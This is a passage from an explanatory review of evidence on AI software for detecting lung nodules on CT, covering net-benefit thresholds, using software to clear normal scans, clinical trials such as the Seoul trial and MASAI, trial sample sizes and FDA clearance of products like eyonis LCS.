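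| Threshold risk | False alarms that one cancer is worth | Hwang | Park | Lo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | −250 | +50 | +450 |
| 1% | 99 | −654 | −253 | +147 |
| 2% | 49 | −1,474 | −868 | −468 |

If people are called back at a 2% risk of cancer, the software does more harm than good on all three sets of figures. At the International Lung Screening Trial's threshold of 6%, finding one cancer justifies only about 16 false alarms, and all three sets of figures give far more than that. Hwang's figures are the least favorable. On those, the software would be worthwhile only for a doctor willing to call people back at a risk of 0.19%, which is lower than the average risk of everyone who came for screening.

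Choosing the threshold is a value judgement, and patients may reasonably disagree with their doctors about it. Someone terrified of cancer might accept 500 false alarms. The formula also counts finding a harmless cancer the same as finding a deadly one, so it can't correct for overdiagnosis.

Geppert, Auguste and colleagues (2025) modelled costs and years of healthy life in *Software with artificial intelligence-derived algorithms for detecting and analysing lung nodules*, a longer report for NICE, England's health guidance body. Software-assisted reading was cost-effective for screening in every scenario they tried. For people scanned because of symptoms or for an unrelated reason, they estimated that it would cost more than unaided reading and produce less health. The screening result is more favourable than the table above would suggest, but Geppert and colleagues found no study that had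 measured what happened to patients, and they call their results highly uncertain.

### Could software clear normal scans by itself?

Most screening scans show nothing that needs action, and radiologists spend much of their time confirming this. Several teams have proposed using software as a first reader that would clear the scans it classified as negative, so radiologists would read only the rest.

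Supporters often cite a high NPV, but at this cancer rate almost anything has one. Suppose that a clinic tosses a coin for each of its million scans and clears the half that come up heads. It clears 497,500 people without cancer and 2,500 with it, so

NPV = 497,500 ÷ 500,000 = 99.5%

The coin misses half of the cancers, so an NPV of 99.5% or even 99.8% is not evidence of safety unless the number of missed cancers is reported with it.

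In the most widely reported test, *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran commercial software on the first scans of 1,252 people from a British screening trial, 31 of whom had lung cancer. They report a negative predictive value (NPV) of 99.8% and say the software could cut radiologists' workload by up to 79%. A coin toss would have had an NPV of 97.5% in this group, and a higher one in most screening programmes, where cancer is much less common.

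The software marked all 31 cancers but classified one as negative because the nodule was smaller than 100 mm³, or about 5.8 mm across if it was round. A University of Liverpool press release, reproduced in Healthcare in Europe's *AI shows potential for workload reduction in lung cancer screening*, says that no cancers were missed. That is true of detection, but if the software had been the first reader, no radiologist would have looked at that patient's scan.

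The software missed one of 31 cancers, or 3.2%. At 0.5% prevalence, that would mean about 160 missed cancers per million people screened, but with so few cancers in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 800. Radiologists miss cancers too, so they might have overlooked some of the 160. When an expert panel judged both, the software made fewer errors than the radiologists did.

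The 79% is also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The expert panel called 815 scans negative, including 92% of those the software cleared. If the software had cleared 79% of the scans, or 989, 92% of those would be 910, more than the panel's 815. *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software flagged 34% of the same participants. That would leave 66% to clear, which fits the other numbers better and would still greatly reduce the number of scans left to read.

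*Feasibility of AI as first reader* (2025) directly compared the errors of software and radiologists on 3,678 first scans from a second European trial, 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN. After these scans, doctors referred 102 people for a clinical work-up. As first reader, the software would have missed three of the 102 and the radiologists 12.

The software wrongly called 31 scans negative and the radiologists 407. These add up to all 438 errors in the study, so no scan was counted as an error for both. The most likely explanation is that the expert panel reviewed only disagreements, in which case a nodule that both missed would not count against either. The errors also concern nodules above a certain volume, and software measures volume consistently while people find it hard to judge by eye. The error counts therefore don't show how many cancers each would have missed.

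In Stockholm, the software did less well at finding nodules. It missed or underrated nodules in 29 of the 207 women whose scans needed follow-up, although all 29 would have counted as negative under newer European rules based on volume. It correctly cleared 49% of all scans. It did not miss any of the 15 cancers, but the radiologists read the scans with its report, so they were also a little more likely to miss any cancer it missed.

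A clean record on 15 cancers is weak evidence anyway. When a test misses none of n cancers, its true miss rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

which is 20% for 15 cancers. To show that software misses fewer than 1%, researchers would need about 300 cancers without a single miss. At 0.5% prevalence, that means screening 60,000 people.

Meesun Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital tested whether clearing scans is the best use of the software. According to AuntMinnie's *How can AI best help in LDCT lung cancer screening?*, five radiologists shared the scans of 366 people, almost all men, and read them once with software and once without. From these readings, the researchers worked out what would have happened under three arrangements.

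| Use of the software | Sensitivity for nodules in category 3 or higher | Average reading time |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 164 seconds |
| Assistant: radiologists use it on every scan | 64.8% | 161 seconds |
| First reader: radiologists read only flagged scans | 62.9% | 143 seconds |
| Backup: radiologists reread a scan if the software rates it higher | 66.4% | 225 seconds |

Using the software as a backup was slow because it rated 38.8% of scans higher than the radiologist had, and each of those needed a second look. *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2025) found that only the first-reader arrangement had a higher net benefit than radiologists working alone. The other arrangements led to more recalls without identifying more patients with cancer.

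The improvement was small, though. With the software, the recall rate fell from 22.1% to 20.8% and specificity rose from 88.8% to 90.3% (the figures without it are from *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening*). In a group of 366, that is about five fewer people recalled. The software cleared only 15.3% of the scans, far fewer than in the European studies. A group of this size would normally include only a handful of cancers, too few to show that clearing scans is safe.

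Chest CT scans can also show significant abnormalities other than nodules. If software cleared 660,000 of a million scans, and 7.5% of those showed such an abnormality, as in the NLST, about 50,000 people would have one that no radiologist saw. A clinic would have to use other software to look for these abnormalities or accept missing them.

Giving the work to less specialised staff is another way to save radiologists' time, but the one study of this in the Warwick review was discouraging. Two radiographers with no experience of reporting chest CT found 71% of actionable nodules using software, whereas experienced radiologists had found 91% without it.

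### Longer gaps between scans

Software could also reduce the workload by identifying people who can safely wait longer for their next scan. England's programme already recommends a two-year gap for people with no nodules or only very small ones. In *Recalibration of a Deep Learning Model for Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Images*, Landy, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether some people with larger nodules could also wait two years.

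Landy and colleagues used 10,831 NLST scans that showed a solid nodule of at least 5 mm but did not lead to a cancer diagnosis before the next yearly scan. That next scan found cancer in 195 cases, or 1.8%. A deep-learning classifier from the British company Optellum had already scored how likely the nodules were to be cancerous when scanned. The researchers converted these scores into the risk of a cancer diagnosis a year later, then worked out which diagnoses would have been delayed if the people at lowest risk had skipped a scan.

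| Method of choosing the 66% who wait two years | AUC | Cancers diagnosed a year late, of 195 |
|---|---|---|
| Lung-RADS category 2 | 0.69 | 69 |
| Formula using smoking history and nodule features | 0.79 | 43 |
| Deep-learning score | 0.87 | 20 |

This is a better use of a risk score than most, because a small error in one person's risk makes little difference and many scans can be avoided. Using the deep-learning score would have avoided 7,148 scans but delayed 20 diagnoses, or about 357 scans avoided per delayed diagnosis. Adding patients' smoking histories to the score did not raise its AUC.

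Extending the longer gap between scans to more people quickly worsens the trade-off. Moving from 66% to 80% of people would avoid another 1,517 scans and delay 18 more diagnoses, or 84 scans avoided for each additional delayed diagnosis. Moving from 80% to 90% would avoid only 32 scans for each additional delayed diagnosis.

If the 62-year-old woman's 9 mm nodule had not grown by her three-month scan, she might have been a candidate for a two-year gap before the next one. The score would have assigned that gap to 1,068 of the 2,023 scans with nodules of 8 to 10 mm, and three of those people would have had their cancer diagnosed late. Lung-RADS sorts mainly by size and would have kept most of the 1,068 on a shorter schedule.

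Nobody in the NLST waited two years between scans, so the harm of a delay is unknown. When Landy and colleagues set the threshold to delay about 10% of the cancers, 14 of the 19 delayed cancers with a known stage were at stage I or II when the yearly scan found them, and those patients have the most to lose from another year's growth. The classifier was also trained on other NLST scans, and the researchers fitted the new risks to the same data they tested them on. They corrected for this statistically, but recommend testing the method on another population before any clinic relies on it. They also left out people with only hazy nodules, for whom a longer gap between scans might make the most sense.

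## What have studies in working clinics found?

The estimates for a million people screened rest mainly on experiments and stored scans. In a working clinic, the radiologist's report affects who comes back for another scan, and researchers can follow what happens to those people. They can look for an effect of the software at five points, listed here from the nearest to the scan to the furthest from it:

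| Outcome | Example for the 62-year-old woman | What could show that software improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules found | The radiologist reports her 9 mm nodule | A randomised trial with hundreds of people |
| Decisions changed | She returns in three months instead of a year | A randomised trial with hundreds of people |
| Cancers found early | Doctors diagnose her cancer while surgery can still cure it | A randomised trial with tens of thousands of people, followed for a year or more |
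| Cancers missed between screens | A tumour causes symptoms before her next scan | A randomised trial with over 100,000 people per group, followed until the next screening round |
| Deaths | She dies of lung cancer | A still larger randomised trial, followed for about ten years |

A randomised trial randomly assigns patients to have their scans read by a radiologist with or without the software, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. A before-and-after study compares a clinic's results from before and after it started using the software, so new staff, new scanners or different patients can also affect the result. A study of a single group can show whether the software runs reliably and how many cancers the clinic found, but not how many it would have found without the software.

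Survival after diagnosis can be a misleading shortcut for measuring deaths. Suppose a man will die of lung cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, he survives for three years. If software reveals the tumour at 64, he survives for six and counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 70. This is called lead-time bias. Trials avoid it by counting lung cancer deaths among everyone in each group, whether or not they were diagnosed.

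### The Seoul trial

The most direct evidence on lung CT comes from a randomised trial at Seoul National University Hospital, which Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*. This trial is separate from Hwang's 2021 study in the Warwick review. The 911 participants had chosen to have a low-dose CT scan during a health check-up between May and September 2025. Their mean age was 62, and 517 were men. Radiologists read 447 of the scans with AI software and 464 without it.

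Each scan was read by one of ten chest radiologists, who reported only nodules of 4 mm or more. According to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, the radiologists had one to 25 years' experience after specialist training. Coreline Soft's Aview Lung Nodule CAD software detected, classified and measured nodules, and its results appeared in the system the radiologists normally used to view scans.

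| Result | Without software | With software | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per scan | 172 seconds | 187 seconds | 0.23 |
| Scans with any reported nodule | 32.6% | 52.9% | 0.002 |
| Scans in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 10.3% | 16.9% | 0.03 |
| Follow-up LDCT recommended | 7.4% | 15.3% | 0.04 |
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 0 | 0 | – |

The software saved no time here, although it had made reading faster in several experiments. Reading took 15 seconds longer with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Hwang's team suggested that the software did not work smoothly with the hospital's older computer systems, and that radiologists checked its output more carefully because it affected real patients. The radiologists also had more nodules to describe.

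The increases in nodules and follow-up are unlikely to be due to chance. The published P-value for category 3 or 4 is 0.03. It would be about 0.004 if every reading were independent, so the researchers probably allowed for differences between the ten radiologists. That would make their result a better guide to what other radiologists would do.

With the software, radiologists reported actionable nodules in 66 more of every 1,000 people scanned. Some of those nodules could be early cancers that a busy radiologist would have overlooked, which would support using the software. However, 79 more people per 1,000 were told to have another scan, about double the number without software, and no cancer diagnoses had resulted.

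The trial cannot settle this disagreement, partly because it had no reference standard for the nodules. Its detection rate is the share of scans on which a radiologist reported a nodule, so the rate would also have risen if the software had marked blood vessels as nodules and the radiologists had accepted those marks.

The number of people is also too small. An increase of 6.6 percentage points among 447 people is about 30 extra people with an actionable nodule. In the NLST, 3.6% of positive scans led to a cancer diagnosis. At that rate, the 30 people would have about one cancer between them, and the chance of seeing none would be

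(1 − 0.036)³⁰ = 0.33

So finding no cancers among the extra nodules would not be surprising even if those nodules were as dangerous as the ones in the NLST. By the rule of 3 ÷ n, the result is consistent with a cancer rate of up to about 10% among the extra nodules. The true rate is probably much lower, because the NLST enrolled heavy smokers, while these people were having a general check-up.

Hwang and colleagues also followed participants only briefly, for a median of 215 days with software and 216 without. Many people with a category 3 nodule would have had at most one follow-up scan by then, and a slow-growing tumour could take years to become apparent. Until somebody follows these participants for longer, or repeats the trial with many more people, the result supports conclusions only about what radiologists report and recommend, not about cancer.

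### Software in everyday use

Several hospitals have reported results from routine use without randomising anyone. Two of these studies at least had an earlier period for comparison.

*Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes the larger study, led by Jasika Paramasamy of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Her team compared 19,190 chest CT scans from before nodule software was introduced with 20,133 from afterwards. The median reporting time, adjusted for other differences, fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. Reporting time fell by 25% for thoracic radiologists but only 2.6% for general radiologists.

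The software may not explain all of this time saving. The biggest saving was on scans timed to the patient's heartbeat, which doctors usually order to examine the heart or the aorta. Reporting time for these scans fell from 28.5 to 16.8 minutes. A program that only assesses nodules seems unlikely to save 12 minutes on them, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The times also came from computer logs, so they could include interruptions such as phone calls. Paramasamy's team did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows whether the faster reports were as good.

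The other before-and-after study covered three US clinics for patients with lung nodules. *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* compares the clinics' activity in the 12.5 months before and after they began using a commercial program to identify patients and manage their care:

| Monthly average, all three clinics | Before | After | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
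| New patients | 11.0 | 18.6 | 0.0002 |
| Invasive procedures | 5.0 | 7.8 | 0.009 |
| Lung cancers | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.32 |
| Early-stage lung cancers | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.10 |

The clinics clearly saw more patients and did more procedures. They did 2.8 more procedures a month and diagnosed 0.8 more cancers. The paper concludes that the extra activity led to the extra diagnoses, but the increase in diagnoses could easily be chance. If the program led to earlier diagnoses, later-stage cancers should eventually have become rarer. They fell only from 1.6 to 1.4 a month, though a year may be too soon to see a change. The median time from the first CT scan to diagnosis was 58 days before the program and 57 after.

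The PINPOINT pilot, at six hospitals in the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Portugal, looked for nodules on scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. McNulty (2026), in *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis*, reports that the hospitals ran detection software on every chest CT for an average of 14 months. They also set up a web-based "virtual nodule clinic", in which a staff member tracked referrals and follow-up scans. US studies have found that two out of three patients with nodules found this way do not get appropriate follow-up.

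The numbers shrank quickly at each step:

| Step | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a chest CT | 65,344 |
| Software flagged an abnormality | 40,954 |
| Radiologist identified a nodule for the virtual clinic | 619 |
| Doctors diagnosed lung cancer | 10 |

The software worked on 99.5% of the 114,644 scans, and every hospital kept using it. The pilot is therefore good evidence that hospitals can run such software at scale, but much weaker evidence about cancer. The published cancer rate of 1.6% represents 10 of the 619 patients in the virtual clinic. Among all patients whose scans the software flagged, the rate was 0.02%, or about one in 4,100.

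All ten cancers were at an early stage, perhaps partly because a patient with an obvious large tumour would probably have gone straight to a cancer specialist instead of the virtual clinic. The hospitals also used the virtual clinic unevenly, so the 619 patients are unlikely to include everyone who needed follow-up. The study had no control group, and the researchers have yet to make their planned comparison with earlier years. DeepHealth's *The PINPOINT project* describes the programme as a partnership between the AI company Aidence and the drug company AstraZeneca.

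The software in PINPOINT flagged 62.7% of patients, so radiologists also have to dismiss many flags, and a flag by itself gives them little information.

Radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital seem to have disregarded their software even more often. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy compared the output of an FDA-cleared tool with the radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive routine scans. The two agreed fully on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in only 104 cases (16%). They disagreed about an actionable nodule in 340 cases (52%). The disagreement was about whether the nodule was there in 180 cases, its size in 70, which lobe it was in in 50, and whether it was solid or hazy in 40.

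A senior radiologist then reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original report in all but two. However, the test put the software at a disadvantage. The radiologists could see its output as they wrote their reports, so if the software marked a nodule that a radiologist had overlooked and she added it to her report, the case counted as an agreement. The reviewer could also see the original report, and the disagreements were not checked against biopsies or follow-up scans.

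The 52% is probably too high for another reason. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues defined an actionable nodule in roughly the usual way, as Lung-RADS category 3 or higher, yet their published examples include nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm, which are too small to qualify. The study is still a useful warning that a hospital cannot copy the software's measurements into a report unchecked. It can't show whether the tool made the radiologists' reports better or worse, because it had no comparison group of scans read without the software.

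Hong Kong has tried software-assisted screening in people who have never smoked. The European Society for Medical Oncology's *AI-Assisted CT Screening Finds Early Lung Cancers in High-Risk Never-Smokers* gives the main result in its title. A screening study at the city's Prince of Wales Hospital, apparently the same programme, has a single group of participants and no control group, according to the trial-listing website Syfrah.

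A programme of this kind can show that CT finds early cancers in people who have never smoked, but not how many of those cancers radiologists would have found without software or how many were overdiagnosed.

### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

Two large trials of software for other kinds of scan give a better idea of its later effects. LungIMPACT tested whether software could speed up diagnosis by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff in England. Five hospital trusts took part between July 2023 and December 2024.

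The trial randomised days instead of patients. On all days, the software, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, processed every X-ray, and radiologists could see its findings. On some days it also alerted staff to X-rays it classified as abnormal, so that they could report those first.

| Median time from X-ray | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
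| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To urgent referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers did not differ significantly either.

Getting a report 13 hours sooner shortens a 46-day wait by only about 1%. The rest of the wait is for appointments, CT scans and biopsies, which the software did not affect. In April 2025 the median wait for a chest CT in England was 15 days. Only 88 patients in the group with alerts had a CT on the same day as their X-ray, compared with 84 in the other group.

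An earlier trial by some of the same researchers cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. In that trial, the hospital sped up reporting and also changed what happened afterward. Radiographers read each X-ray immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day.

LungIMPACT included 558 lung cancers, enough to be informative. Woznitza's team had planned it to detect a reduction of 10 days. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% faster (roughly eight days) to 16% slower (roughly seven days), so a 10-day benefit is unlikely, but a benefit of a few days remains possible.

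Both groups in the trial had the software, so the trial did not test whether having it is useful. One later analysis suggests that it might be, because acting on the software's findings might have brought some diagnoses forward. In 53 patients with cancer, the software had classified the X-ray as abnormal but the human report was normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-rays were classified as abnormal by both the software and the human report.

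It would also have meant a lot of extra work. The software's results differed from the reports for 28,261 X-rays, nearly a third of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. For some of the 53 patients, the software's abnormal finding may also have been unrelated to the cancer.

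*AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a multinational study that used software to help identify 209 undiagnosed lung cancers among nearly 500,000 routine X-rays, or about one per 2,400 X-rays. As in PINPOINT, the count alone does not show how much later doctors would have found those cancers without the software, or whether the delay would have mattered.

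### Cancers missed between screens

The Swedish trial MASAI went further than any of these studies by counting the cancers that breast screening had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomised 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it marked suspicious areas.

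The researchers then counted interval cancers, including any diagnosed within two years of a woman's last screen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the trial's earlier results for workload and cancers found at screening.

| Result | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
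| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not prove a reduction. The trial was designed only to test whether the software could save work without raising the rate by more than 20%, and the software met that standard.

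Sensitivity did rise significantly (P = 0.031), but interval cancers are better evidence of benefit. MASAI's sensitivity counts interval cancers as misses:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Suppose that the extra cancers found with software had all been harmless, and that interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Sensitivity would still have risen, to

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%

About two-thirds of the increase would therefore have appeared even if the software had prevented no missed cancers. Although overdiagnosis can raise sensitivity, it can't reduce the number of women who come back with a lump between screens.

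In MASAI, screening with software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screen or perhaps never. The software group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48). These differences are encouraging, but MASAI reports them only descriptively.

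No comparable trial seems to exist for lung CT. MASAI's result can't substitute for one, because the saving in work came from replacing two readers with one, and many lung screening programmes already use only one. False alarms also did not increase in MASAI, whereas radiologists in Seoul recommended follow-up twice as often when they used software.

### How many people a lung trial would need

MASAI's size gives a hint of why lung trials have stopped at the nearer outcomes. Suppose that a trial compares two groups of equal size, in which the outcome happens to a share p₁ of people without software and p₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

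n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If screening finds cancer in 1.0% of people without software and 1.2% with it, then

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0119) ÷ 0.002² ≈ 43,000

An extra two cancers per 1,000 people would be a large benefit, and it would still take about 86,000 participants to show it. Among people at lower risk, a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% would take about 86,000 in each group. The requirement grows quickly for the later outcomes:

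| Outcome | Without software | With software | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable nodule reported | 10% | 17% | 370 |
| Cancer found at screening | 1.0% | 1.2% | 43,000 |
| Cancer missed between screens | 0.165% | 0.123% | 133,000 |
| Death from lung cancer within ten years | 2.4% | 2.28% | 249,000 |

The third row starts from the 44 people in the NLST's CT group who had a cancer diagnosis after a negative scan, and assumes that software prevents a quarter of such cases. The fourth starts from the death rate among NELSON's screened men and assumes a 5% reduction. Both assumptions are guesses, but less optimistic ones would require even more people. The formula also leaves out differences between radiologists, and including them would increase every number.

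The Seoul trial had enough people for the first row but only about a hundredth of the number needed for the second. NELSON showed a fall in deaths with 13,195 men because it compared screening with no screening, and screening has a far bigger effect than adding software to a radiologist's reading.

A paired design, in which radiologists can revise each reading after seeing the software's output, needs far fewer people. If the software helped radiologists find two more cancers per 1,000 scans and never led them to dismiss one, about 4,000 people would be enough to show the increase. But each patient receives only one course of care, so the design can't show whether finding those cancers prevented any deaths.

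### Trials under way

Current studies are much smaller than the later outcomes would require:

| Place | Design | Planned size | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Randomised | 7,294 | Accuracy, efficiency and cost |
| Taipei | Randomised | 1,120 | Cancers diagnosed and false alarms |
| Philadelphia | Randomised | 300 | Whether doctors manage nodules correctly |
| 12 UK hospitals (DOLCE) | Observational | 2,000 | Who could be discharged after the first scan |
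| Chicago | Several groups, not randomised | 2,500 | Use of Sybil's risk scores in screening |

The Guangzhou trial started in July 2024 and is recruiting, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Performance and Healthcare Costs*. It compares reading scans with and without software at community health centres, where expert chest radiologists are scarce. Experts will set the reference standard, and a committee will judge the cases without knowing which group they came from. This review should show whether the extra nodules are real, which the Seoul trial could not. However, with about 3,650 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect an increase in cancers found only if it were at least as large as a rise from 1.0% to 1.8% of participants.

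Researchers in the Taipei trial plan to recruit heavy smokers, people with a family history of lung cancer, and adults having routine check-ups, but they had not started when the trial's registry entry was last updated in December 2025 (Syfrah, 2025). They plan to follow participants until 2031 and count deaths from lung cancer as a secondary outcome. But if 1% of participants have cancer at the first scan, each group of 560 would have only five or six cases, so the trial is more likely to settle how software affects false alarms than how it affects deaths.

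In the Philadelphia trial, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania's nodule clinics assess patients with a newly found nodule of 8 to 30 mm. For half of the patients, chosen at random, the doctors also get a cancer risk score from the company Optellum's software. The researchers then check whether doctors sent malignant nodules for biopsy or treatment and monitored benign ones with further scans. The trial is small, but if doctors make the right choice for 70% of patients without the score, it could reliably detect an improvement to about 83%. The researchers were due to finish collecting the main results in December 2026 (Syfrah (2023)).

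DOLCE tests the same company's software on nodules found by chance. *Determining the impact of an artificial intelligence tool* (O'Dowd, Berovic and Callister, 2024) describes the study as non-interventional. The researchers compare standard care with care guided by the software's score, and count how many patients with benign nodules, and how many with cancer, each approach would discharge after the first scan. They can then weigh the scans saved against the cancers wrongly dismissed, but they can't observe how doctors and patients would act if the score decided their care.

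Patient.info's *DOLCE* page still lists the study as recruiting, although it gives a start date of March 2023 and an estimated completion date of August 2025. The recruiting status may be out of date, because CenterWatch's version of the entry was last updated in April 2025.

Researchers in Chicago are giving people their own Sybil scores. FindATrial's *Precision lung cancer screening using AI risk scores and blood biomarkers* describes a study of people aged 50 to 80, including some who fall outside the current US screening criteria. It began in March 2026 and should finish in February 2028, according to WhichTrial's *Advancing Precision-Based Lung Cancer Screening*. According to Power's *AI Screening for Lung Cancer*, participants watch a video about Sybil, review their score and complete surveys, while a separate group receives no score. The study could show how people respond to a risk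 score, for example whether those with low scores stop coming for scans. However, people are not randomly assigned to receive a score, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect whether they return.

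## What evidence do regulators and health services ask for?

Companies can sell lung CT software without a trial showing that it prevents deaths. A regulator first decides whether a company may sell its product, mainly by asking whether it is reasonably safe and works as described. A hospital or health service then decides whether to use it, and also has to ask whether it is worth the money and staff time, and whether patients would do better with it than with a radiologist alone.

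### How the US classifies the software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices in three classes (*Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification*, 2025). Class I devices need only general controls, such as registering the product and following manufacturing standards. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device. Class III devices need full premarket approval because they support life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and general and special controls may not be enough.

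Software that helps doctors read medical images is usually in class II:

| Type | Task | Lung CT example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks possible nodules | Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI | Test of the software alone, sometimes a reader study |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Scores a nodule that a doctor has selected | RevealAI-Lung | Software-alone test and reader study |
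| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Finds nodules and scores them | Median's eyonis LCS | Software-alone test and reader study |
| Triage (CADt) | Moves urgent scans up the queue | – | Software-alone test, including how fast it sends alerts |

To sell a class II product of this kind in the US, a company files a 510(k), which has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The company does not have to show that either product has improved anyone's health.

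The special controls require evidence about the new product itself. According to Innolitics' *Median LCS (internal name) / eyonis LCS (trade name) (1.0)*, a company with combined detection and diagnosis software has to report how accurate the software is on its own and show that doctors read scans better with it. The test scans must represent typical patients, with extra cases added only where an important group would otherwise be too small.

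The rules for lung CT detection software are looser. FDA guidance covers both kinds of test but recommends a reader study only in some cases. The FDA (2026) cleared Fujifilm's product in this category in May. A company may also test its software in a working clinic, but the FDA accepts that this may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the study would need too many patients. Lung cancer is that rare among people screened for it, so companies usually submit stored scans.

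### One product's public summary

On 6 February 2026, the FDA cleared eyonis LCS from Median Technologies, whose researchers reported an AUC of 0.975 on NLST scans. The predicate, meaning the already authorized device used for comparison, was Transpara, which reads mammograms. The FDA accepted the comparison because both products help doctors find and judge suspicious spots on screening images. Median still had to test its own software, because Transpara's accuracy on mammograms is not evidence of how well eyonis LCS reads lung scans.

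The public summary from the FDA (2026), which Median wrote, describes a test of the software alone on 1,147 patients, 342 of them with cancer. The scans came from five academic centres in Europe and the US and two private data suppliers. The AUC was 0.904, sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity was 80.25%. To pass, the software needed both sensitivity and specificity above 70%. A product that only just passed would miss almost 3 in 10 cancers and flag almost 3 in 10 people without cancer.

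In its announcement of the clearance, Median Technologies (2026) gave much better figures: 93.3% sensitivity and 92.4% specificity on a "lung cancer screening reference population". For a million people of whom 1% have cancer, the two sets of figures would mean:

| Per million people screened | FDA summary | Company announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 1,550 | 670 |
| False alarms | 195,500 | 75,200 |
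| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Case mix could explain much of the gap. The test set in the FDA summary had more cancers, more large nodules and more spiky ones than ordinary screening would. Large or spiky benign nodules are hard to tell from cancer, so specificity in a screening clinic may well be above 80%. But the announcement doesn't give the number of patients or a margin of error, so it is weaker evidence than the summary.

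The announcement's explanation of the software's negative predictive value is also wrong. A value of 99.9% means that 1 in 1,000 people whom the software clears has cancer, which is a false negative. The announcement instead presents the figure as evidence of very few false positives, "1 per 1,000". With a specificity of 92.4%, the software would give false positives for 76 of every 1,000 people without cancer.

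The summary also covers the reader study of 16 US radiologists and 480 patients, in which the software raised the average AUC only slightly. Specificity rose from 49.5% to 53.6%, a gain of 4.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 8.0). Sensitivity rose from 92.5% to 93.75%, which could easily be chance. The radiologists also agreed more often about follow-up when they used the software, but this is useful only if they agreed on the right answer, and copying the software's mistakes would also increase agreement.

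The evidence supports a small reduction in false alarms among hard cases. It doesn't show whether the software finds cancers earlier, or what happens when a busy radiologist uses it on ordinary scans. Cases counted as benign after only 12 months without growth, so they could have included a few slow-growing cancers.

The clearance also excludes people whose only cancer is purely hazy or lies in the centre of the chest. A clinic can't apply that exclusion in advance, because it can't identify these people until someone has read the scan. The software's sensitivity for all lung cancers is therefore likely to be lower than the published figure.

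### Cleared for some nodules and not others

The approved use can be narrower than a product's name suggests. A week before eyonis, the FDA cleared RevealAI-Lung, which scores only nodules that a radiologist has selected. It raised radiologists' AUC from 0.54 to 0.72, according to the FDA (2026) summary. Optellum's software, the predicate device for that clearance, had raised the AUC of radiologists and lung doctors from 0.819 to 0.888. The larger gain doesn't show that RevealAI-Lung is better, because the radiologists in its study were close to guessing without help, so its test cases were probably much harder.

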